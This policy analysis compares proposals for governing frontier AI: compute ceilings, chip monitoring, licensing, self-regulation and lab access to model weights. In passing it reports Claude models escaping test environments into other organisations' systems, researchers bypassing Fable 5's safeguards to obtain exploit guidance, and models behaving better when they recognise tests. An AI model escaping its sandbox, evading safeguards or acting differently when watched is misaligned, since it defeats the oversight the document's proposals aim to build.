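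Models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP already exist, and a ban on new training would not remove them. Miotti's treaty would forbid countries from possessing or using any system above the ceiling, which would mean shutting down products that many people use. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models but strictly limit further training. Companies would then keep systems that the public lab could not match, at least until it obtained copies or, with an exemption, trained its own. A government that wants to end the lag quickly would therefore have to require companies to give the lab their strongest models, or at least let the lab's researchers study them.

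### How a fixed ceiling loosens

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that, as training methods improve, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If the ceiling stays at T, then after t years it permits models that would once have taken

T × 3ᵗ.

If a compute ceiling stays fixed for two years, developers can then build AI under it that would originally have required nine times as much compute. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, governments would have to cut the ceiling each year to a third of the previous year's level. The table starts from 10²⁴ FLOP.

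| Years after adoption | A fixed ceiling permits what once took | Ceiling needed to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At this rate, a developer could legally train an equally capable model from scratch after about 15 months, and one as capable as Grok 4 after less than six years. If the ceiling started at 10²⁶ FLOP, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would be legal after about 18 months.

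Even a compute ceiling that nobody updates would slow AI progress considerably. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold annually, so a hundredfold increase takes less than two years. With compute fixed and only efficiency improving, it would take more than four. The ceiling might also slow efficiency gains, since researchers find many of them by running large experiments.

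All the designs allow governments or their agency to adjust the threshold. Under Miotti's treaty, countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body lower it at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. If the two governments can't agree, the threshold by default stays where it is and becomes looser in practice. A treaty could reverse this default by cutting the threshold to a third of its level each year unless members voted to keep it higher, though such a formula would go wrong if progress sped up or stalled.

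A falling compute ceiling would eventually restrict ordinary academic research. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop the efficiency gains as well, by banning research that makes general AI more capable. They point out that progress can come in jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes these checks more practical than they sound. The ban would still be an extraordinary restriction on science, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such bans are normally a bad idea. A public lab would complicate the ban, because its own researchers would probably discover some of the forbidden methods.

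### Gains made after training

Developers can improve a model after its initial training run by training it further on selected tasks (post-training), giving it tools, or letting it reason for longer before answering. A compute limit that counted only the initial run would not cover any of these methods.

The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training and treats any further training of an older model as post-training. A company with a model as large as Grok 4 could therefore add at most one five-thousandth of the compute originally used to train it. The rule would have to add up successive runs on the same model, since ten runs just under the limit would otherwise total almost 10²⁴ FLOP.

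Longer reasoning and better instructions involve no training, so neither limit covers them. Miotti's treaty lists new prompting methods as one reason to revise the thresholds, but lowering the threshold for new models doesn't restrict a strong model that a company already has. Scher and colleagues say that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. This is their main argument for acting early. A ceiling therefore does less good the longer governments wait, even if they eventually set it at the right level.

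### Watching the chips

Governments can enforce a compute ceiling only if they can find the computers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A seller can refuse to supply chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Inspectors can count operations, and only a few companies can make the best chips or the machines that produce them.

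The paper describes several possible tools, some much closer to being ready than others:

- an international registry that records who owns each advanced chip;
- a duty on cloud companies and AI developers to report large training runs;
- monitoring that reveals the type of work a data centre is doing without exposing the customer's data;
- physical limits on the connections between chips, so that only small groups can train a model together;
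- controls that require several parties to approve a risky run before the chips will carry it out.

Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police first find the chips companies have already bought, by comparing sales records, electricity use and tips from insiders. Owners would then move the chips into monitored buildings. Inspectors would need continuous physical access at first, because methods for checking a chip's work remotely are still immature. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside those buildings.

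The cluster limit protects the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling much better than it protects the lower thresholds. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a secret run at the ceiling would be too slow to be practical. But they would reach the 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold in 18 days and the 10²³ FLOP post-training limit in six months.

Falling computing needs would weaken this protection too. After two years of threefold annual gains, the same 16 chips could produce in under seven months a model that had once taken them five years. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do the work of all 16. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller machines and finally home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. To protect privacy, Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from any controls.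 A government can follow that advice for a few years, but unless efficiency gains slow, it will eventually have to choose between privacy and the ceiling.

### Whether the lab should be exempt

Opponents of exempting an international lab from a compute limit argue that the limit is needed because nobody, including the lab, knows how to build the most powerful systems safely. If the ceiling is low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, governments will want to cross it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that crossing it might be disastrous, crossing it is too dangerous for the lab as well. They add that people can accept a ban with no exceptions, but that an exemption sounds like a grab for power.

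This is a strong argument against an exempt lab that races, but a weaker one against a lab that moves slowly, because the risk of crossing a ceiling depends on how the lab does it. A single lab has no commercial rival, so it can repeat its tests or stop for a year without losing customers, and it would choose the cautious pace in Gan's race model. MAGIC's rule of stopping until researchers have shown that a model is safe would fit that pace, provided the governments funding MAGIC didn't demand results.

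Scher and colleagues side with the opponents. They argue that a joint project would face the same unsolved problem as the companies, which is how to make a superintelligent system do what people want. They acknowledge that their proposal would mean giving up the medicines and other benefits that stronger models might bring. A public lab could still usefully study existing models, build tests and supply inspectors, and it would not fall behind, because nobody could legally train anything bigger.

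A government could also apply the ceiling to everyone at first, and exempt the lab only after an outside body had approved its security and its plan for a particular training run. This would remove the cover problem immediately, since the ceiling would already bind companies, whatever the lab might later be allowed to train.

### Power in one place

A body with the exclusive right to build the most capable AI could become more powerful than any of its members. Sastry and colleagues list this centralisation of power among the main risks of controlling compute, and Forethought counts it as a reason to prefer well-regulated companies. To reduce the risk, Forethought proposes dividing control. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two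 thirds of the founding members. The other founders would hold 15 per cent between them, just enough to reach two thirds with the United States.

Half of the project's computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide the parts among the founders. These safeguards are sensible but untested, and the American data centres would still be surrounded by American police and soldiers.

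Exclusive development also concentrates power. Scher and colleagues estimate that if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up controlling it. A universal ban avoids giving anyone such a system. But it would give the United States and China, the first members of the proposed executive council, a veto over the rules for the whole world, and a government could misuse the power to track chips and question researchers. That danger seems smaller than the danger of exclusive control of a superintelligence, and courts and legislatures have more experience with it.

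### Countries that refuse

American policy currently makes any such agreement less likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI "wins" and his government's promise to remove regulatory barriers to doing so. They think that racing could leave the United States behind a rival, start a war, or let AI escape human control. They also find that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that wanted a limit might find a willing partner in China.

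The proposals depend on leaders changing their minds. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and propose smaller steps in the meantime. Forethought lists more material incentives for the United States to join a project, including shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. US allies could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. Forethought concedes that such threats look far-fetched today and would become plausible only if governments believed that AGI was close. States that joined might still not keep to the limit.

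Countries outside the agreement could keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. That delay would be useful, but too short for the decades of work they think safety may require.

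All the designs except Miotti's treaty therefore use trade as well as law. Under Forethought's design, countries that stay below the ceiling would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members won't use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Scher and colleagues would start with export controls and sanctions, and would allow members to disrupt a dangerous project if those failed. The threat of disruption might deter a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could cause the kind of war that Rendall and colleagues want to avoid. A ceiling could therefore probably survive refusals by a few smaller countries for some years, but it would achieve little unless both China and the United States joined.

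### OpenAI's call for limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published the essay *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a well-behaved system could be beyond human control if nobody understood it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model.

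The essay suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words, so a lower score is better. An advantage over counting FLOP is that the limit would not loosen as methods improved, because a more efficient algorithm lowers the score however little computing it uses.

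A limit based on perplexity would also have gaps. Scores depend on the text in the test, and a company could train a model to do worse on it. Letting a model reason for longer can make it more capable without changing its perplexity. No particular score corresponds to human intelligence, so perplexity alone can't show how far a system exceeds people. OpenAI accepts part of this, since it wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

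*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026). The essay also favours an industry in which many companies succeed, so it doesn't support an exclusive public lab.

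A legislature can't enforce a compute limit without a number, but it can use the essay to ask OpenAI which number it would accept and which public body should have the power to stop the company. An answer would make OpenAI a useful ally to legislators. If the company keeps praising limits while opposing every specific one, the essay will provide cover much as a powerless public lab would. The essay's demand that developers prove their safeguards before going further is closer to licensing than to a fixed ceiling, and would require an authority that can refuse permission.

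## Licensing private developers

A frontier licence would require a developer to convince an authority that a system was safe enough before training or using it. Governments already treat new medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors this way. In May 2026 the Trump administration considered something similar for AI, which Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared to a Food and Drug Administration review, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. It lets the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees, according to Newsday (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

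### From application to suspension

A licensing law must specify when companies need to apply. Planned training compute is a convenient trigger because a company knows it in advance, whereas regulators often learn what a model can do only after training. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that several governments have settled on about 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny. Since better methods let companies build more capable models below any fixed threshold, the law should add a second trigger based on tested abilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human help.

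Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Its licence application would describe the abilities it expects the model to have, the security of the data centre, the tests it will run during training and the results that would make it stop. The main document would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to write these. The AI company has a harder task because its model doesn't exist yet, so most of its evidence has to come from smaller models and from the controls around the run.

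Outside assessors would then try to reproduce the most important results and look for tests that the company left out. The authority should choose the assessors even if the company pays them. After their review, the authority would approve the application, refuse it or ask for more evidence, and a court could review the decision. Under the framework for CAISI described earlier, a developer could go ahead if the deadline passed without a decision. A true licence must require the developer to wait, because otherwise a government could disable the law by understaffing the authority.

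An approval would come with conditions. The authority might cap the compute for this run and require the company to stop for tests at 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. It could also set a standard for protecting the model weights from theft. RAND has defined five levels of such security. The third is likely to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees but not leading state hackers, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had yet reached it.

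The authority would need to check that the company kept to these conditions and that nobody was training without a licence. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, without learning anything about the content of their work. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run.

Finally, the authority must be able to suspend the licence, within hours in an emergency, and must then justify the decision within days. Stopping a training run causes fairly little disruption because the company can save its progress and resume later, but stopping a released model cuts off every customer who depends on it. No authority can recall a model's weights once the company has published them, so it has to decide beforehand whether to allow publication.

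### Before training, before internal use and before release

Much of the risk from a model comes before its release, but many proposals concentrate on release because that is when the public first encounters the model. A licence that applied only at release would not have covered the testing incidents that developers had disclosed by autumn 2026. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

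It would also give companies a reason to keep a strong model private for longer. They could use it to write code and design its successor while outsiders knew nothing about it, and thieves could steal its weights in the meantime. For example, suppose that 40 per cent of the risk arises before release and that a licence removes 80 per cent of whatever risk it covers. A release-only licence then removes 48 per cent of the total, and one that covers every stage removes 80 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

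The authority should therefore decide separately before training, before internal use and before release, using different evidence each time. Before training, nobody can predict the model's abilities well, so the decision should rest mainly on security and on the rules for stopping. Before internal use, assessors can test the model itself. Testing is a kind of internal use, so the law could allow tests inside a sealed environment and require permission before staff connect the model to the internet, the company's own code or its research computers. The release decision would then depend mostly on what outsiders could do with the model and whether the safeguards would stop them.

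Belfield proposes risk assessments before training, tests during training, and a "release gate" at which regulators could demand more tests or safeguards. The risk assessments could develop into a requirement for approval. He expects governments to add these powers gradually. A government that wants to avoid giving cover to private developers should start with the powers that apply before and during training, because companies already face some public pressure over what they release and very little over what they use internally.

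### What a trailing lab can and can't judge

The authority will need staff to assess models. Suppose five companies each submit four major models a year, and each model requires all three decisions, for a total of 60. If each decision takes ten assessors four weeks, the authority needs 2,400 person-weeks a year, or about 53 assessors working 45 weeks each. A public lab could train and lend that many even if its own models were two years old.

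If the lab published its tests, applicants would know what to expect, and its own training runs would serve as a reference for good practice. If the lab kept complete records of a run and tested its models in a properly sealed environment, a company couldn't easily tell the authority that these practices were impossible. The company could still argue, sometimes correctly, that they wouldn't work on a cluster twenty times as large.

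Assessors will struggle to find everything a model can do if they have never handled a comparable one. They may give it poor instructions or the wrong tools, and then mistake their own failure for the model's. So although a trailing lab's finding of danger is good evidence, its failure to find any is only weak evidence of safety. The lab's assessors would need months of practice on the companies' current systems before the authority could rely on their reassurance.

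A catch-up lab that licensed private developers would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging its competitors. The licensing authority should be a separate body, and the lab should have to apply for licences on the same terms as everyone else.

### How existing rules compare

No government measure adopted in Europe or the United States by early December 2026 amounts to a frontier licence of this kind. The table compares the main measures, along with the 2025 versions of two California bills.

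| Measure | Whom it binds | Prior permission needed? | Who can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | No | European Commission, within the EU |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models reach New York, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | No | Nobody in advance; the attorney general can seek penalties |
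| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers whose models reach Illinois, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | No | Nobody in advance; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| California SB 813 (2025 text) | Developers that choose certification | No | Nobody; a certifier can withdraw its certificate |
| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | AI auditors | Not for developers; auditors enrol with the state | Nobody |
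| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No | The companies themselves |
| A true licence | Every developer above the trigger | Yes | The licensing authority |

Of this group, the EU has the strongest power to stop a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, impose fines, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will exceed that threshold. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before its training ends. But the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer, and the Commission can order a model withdrawn only from the EU market.

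Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which neither New York nor California requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as in New York, while California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company's published safety framework must also cover risks from internal use, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

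These duties are useful, but a company can meet them all and still release a dangerous model. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to securities law because the act makes companies disclose information without letting the state judge which models are good or bad. The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois or New York acts, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out, so enforcement depends on the attorneys general.

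The California bills in the table mainly concern the people who check AI. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of auditors and standards for their conduct. A licensing authority could use both ideas, but neither bill, as written, would have required developers to seek permission before training a model.

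The White House Accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to four layers of control: safeguards around the models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single test method. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. On 3 December, the companies agreed with the administration to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make the accord easier to check, but it is not illegal for a company to miss them.

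Congress has stronger drafts. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June, would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The developers themselves would still not need a licence. A later bill from the same package, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the state laws with federal duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept independent checks, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Senate negotiators were also discussing a legal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft would override state AI laws.

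The Ban Superintelligence Act comes closest to a true licence, despite its name. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, decide what counts as advanced, and have complete access to the companies' buildings and computers. The worst offenders could get 20 years in prison (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

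### The suspension of Fable 5

The United States already has considerable power over the companies it hosts, even without a licensing law. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

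The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. It imposed an export control that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving a foreigner access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of such controls to AI models unprecedented. On 26 June, the department dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls four days later, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days.

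The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

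A trailing public lab could have helped with this dispute. The main question was whether the technique gave attackers anything new, and a lab can answer that without its own frontier system by running the same tasks on older models. A licensing authority with such a lab could have made the comparison in a few days and published it, so that nobody had to rely on the developer's own tests.

The legal basis of the order was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who types a question never receives the model's weights or source code, and that American regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision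 and didn't need to.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to the process. It said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. This comes close to endorsing a licence for release, although the company did not call for a licence for training. The order also had the usual gap, because it did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models or training new ones.

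Foreign governments had no part in the American decisions that cut off and later restored their citizens' access. A European authority could have ordered Fable 5 off the European market, but it had no comparable power over the company's offices and computers.

### Developers in other countries

The seven states that founded the EFAI are home to Mistral AI but to none of the five large American developers. A licensing law limited to companies in their territory would bind their public lab and a few smaller firms, but not the developers at the frontier. Three kinds of leverage could extend the law's reach.

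The most practical option is to control market access, as some American states already do. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois, New York and California laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer. The EU could similarly require proof that a recognised authority had approved a model's training as a condition of selling it in Europe. A company would then have to consider the EU's rules from the start of a project, even if it trained the model in Texas.

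But a developer can stay out of the European market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new multimodal model from the EU because it considered European rules too unpredictable. A company can also keep a system internal, which leaves no product for the EU to block. The EU could address this by applying the condition to the whole company, so that one unlicensed training run anywhere would bar it from selling any of its models in Europe. That would be a strong threat, but it would seriously harm European customers and probably trade with the United States. It would work best if Britain, Japan and other large markets joined.

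Chips are the second source of leverage. Belfield's plan would limit chip imports through a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would set standards for frontier regulation and certify the countries that met them. Certified countries could deny the chips to companies that broke the rules. The agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which links nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards.

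The AI chip supply chain makes licensing more practical than it sounds. Belfield counts only five essential places in it: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The restricted chips are less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, so most buyers would be unaffected. Stockpiling wouldn't help a country for long, because each generation of chips soon becomes uncompetitive. A register of chip owners could begin with reports from six companies.

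Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it as a club of the privileged. A bigger problem for the founders of a European lab is that the agreement puts pressure on countries that import chips, while most frontier developers are in the United States, which designs them. The agreement would stop an American company from moving to a country with no rules, but it would not make the US government adopt rules.

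The Netherlands could try to impose a licence by withholding ASML's machines, the only ones that can print the most advanced chips. This would slow new chip factories but leave the chips in American data centres running. The machines also contain essential parts from California, so the United States could retaliate by withholding those parts and stopping production of the machines. Dutch control over ASML's exports therefore gives the EFAI's founders some influence in negotiations over a licence, but very little ability to impose one.

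The remaining route is agreement with the countries that host the developers. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats and Republicans both support bills that would impose a compulsory safety framework on frontier developers (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But Trump can veto them, and if everyone votes, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. The United States therefore looks unlikely before 2029 to require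 developers to get a licence before training, unless Trump changes his mind, as he might after a serious incident. Although his administration opposed new rules for most of 2026, it shut off a leading model in an afternoon.

China is less hostile to the idea of prior permission. It already makes companies undergo a security assessment and register many public generative AI services, although those checks are largely about content. Verification is the harder problem. Belfield thinks an international agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, espionage and the chip controls. His chip agreement would at least offer China a way to buy advanced chips again if it accepted checks. But in late 2026 Congress was pressing for tighter controls on sales to China, so an American negotiator would have had trouble making that offer.

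The states could begin by each licensing its own developers against a shared minimum standard, which would be a smaller step than creating a common authority. Each state would accept the others' licences if its own assessors had taken part in the assessments. An international lab could train those assessors together and give them the same tests. This is probably the best use of a lab whose founders don't host frontier developers, but it depends on the United States adopting a licence that the others can recognise.

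### Objections to licensing

Companies may capture the licensing authority. An official who hopes to work for one of them later has a reason to be lenient. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the still-confidential framework under which the government reviews frontier models. An authority can reduce the danger by publishing the reasons for its decisions, choosing the assessors itself and making officials wait before they join a developer. A public lab also helps by giving experts another place to work. These measures do not remove the risk, but even a lenient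 authority restricts companies more than having no licensing would.

Licensing could also protect large companies from new rivals. The effect would be small at present, because an application would cost little compared with a frontier training run. If the run cost $1 billion and the application $10 million, the licence would add 1 per cent. The burden would grow as training methods improve, since a licensing requirement based on a model's abilities would eventually apply to much smaller firms. The authority could base its fees on revenue and give newcomers free help from the lab's assessors. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a company with little revenue can still have enough money for frontier training. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell, and such a company would fall below the $500 million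 revenue threshold in the state laws whatever it was training.

Slow decisions are a more serious objection. If the authority takes up to a month over each of the three decisions, it could delay every model by up to three months. Some of that delay is deliberate, because it gives assessors time to find problems. But if only one country requires licenses, it will lose part of its lead during those months. Bad rules could also delay safety improvements, so a company should be able to strengthen its safeguards without asking first, as Anthropic did with its new filter. More funding would help, and the House draft offered CAISI $300 million over three years. If an assessor costs $500,000 a year, including salary and equipment, the 53 assessors in the earlier example would use about a quarter of that.

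Other critics think licensing is too weak. Andrea Miotti, writing in Persuasion in June 2026, argues that tests before release and export controls fall far short, because nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. He wants an international prohibition. Licensing can come close to that if the authority is honest, since it would have to refuse any company that couldn't show how it would keep control. The disagreement is about whether an authority could keep refusing for years while companies and ministers pressed it to approve. A ban written into law is harder to weaken under that pressure, which is a good argument for licensing systems that assessors can judge and prohibiting more capable ones.

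### Letting the industry regulate itself

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for frontier AI. According to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Demis Hassabis had proposed the idea, with the body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

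There is a reasonable case for letting AI companies set their own rules and assess compliance. The companies have the experts and the newest systems, so their assessors would not lag behind. They could pay competitive salaries and change a test in weeks, while a legislature might need a year. Their rules could also apply wherever they operate, which would avoid much of the jurisdiction problem. The American nuclear industry did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, founding an institute whose inspectors grade every nuclear plant. Operators take the grades seriously because one company's accident could ruin the whole industry.

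But American nuclear plants also need a government licence, and the law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Without a similar statute, an AI body could publish good standards, but a member that disliked a decision could leave and keep training models. Meta and xAI were not among the companies that OpenAI named, so two of the five large American developers might never join.

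A body that did attract all five would be more useful, but experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest it might also do more to forestall a law. Congress could avoid this by making membership compulsory and giving a public authority the final decision on whether a company may train, use or release a model. The industry body would then do much of the technical assessment, and the public lab could repeat a sample of its tests to check whether its assessors were too lenient with their employers.

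## Access obligations

Companies would probably accept an access obligation more readily than a licence, because they could still train and release whatever they liked and would only have to let a public body see what they were doing. That body's access might range from published reports to the company's internal systems.

### Levels of access

The table lists seven kinds of access, roughly from least to most. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it works on a particular input.

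| What the lab gets | What it can do | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Compare a company's claims with later events | Nothing new |
| Queries to a released model | Build tests and look for ways round the safeguards | Enough answers to train an imitation |
| Tests before release | Warn of a flaw while the company can still fix it | Launch plans and unannounced abilities |
| Activations and weights | Study how the model reaches its answers | The model itself |
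| Training records | Find out why the model behaves as it does | Methods that would help rivals |
| Incident reports | Compare failures across companies | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet |
| Staff inside the company | Question employees and follow decisions as they happen | Any of the above, through one careless or dishonest person |

Companies choose what goes into their published reports. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the "system cards" they release with new models can give few details of how they got their test results. Querying a model is more informative, and any customer can do it. A legal right to query would mainly give the public lab access to a version of the model without the usual filters and a guarantee that the company won't close the lab's account.

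Querying a model shows only how it behaves, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that researchers are losing the ability to test how models act when they believe nobody is watching. A model's activations may show whether it has recognised a test. Researchers with access to the weights can also retrain the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show.

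Weights are the most dangerous thing to share because a thief who copies them has the model for good. A public lab that held copies from five companies would be a more attractive target than any one of them. Attackers already target outside evaluators. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed that in March thieves had stolen a key to its account for public models. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A public lab could avoid holding copies by sending its researchers to work on the weights inside each company's data centre.

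The public lab may not need the newest weights either. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can develop tests through queries alone. Research into a model's inner workings requires the weights and the design, but perhaps not those of the latest and most sensitive model. A law could therefore let the lab query a new model immediately and access its weights once the company had trained a successor. The lab would give up fairly little by waiting, since it already trails the frontier, but its researchers would discover some new kinds of failure late.

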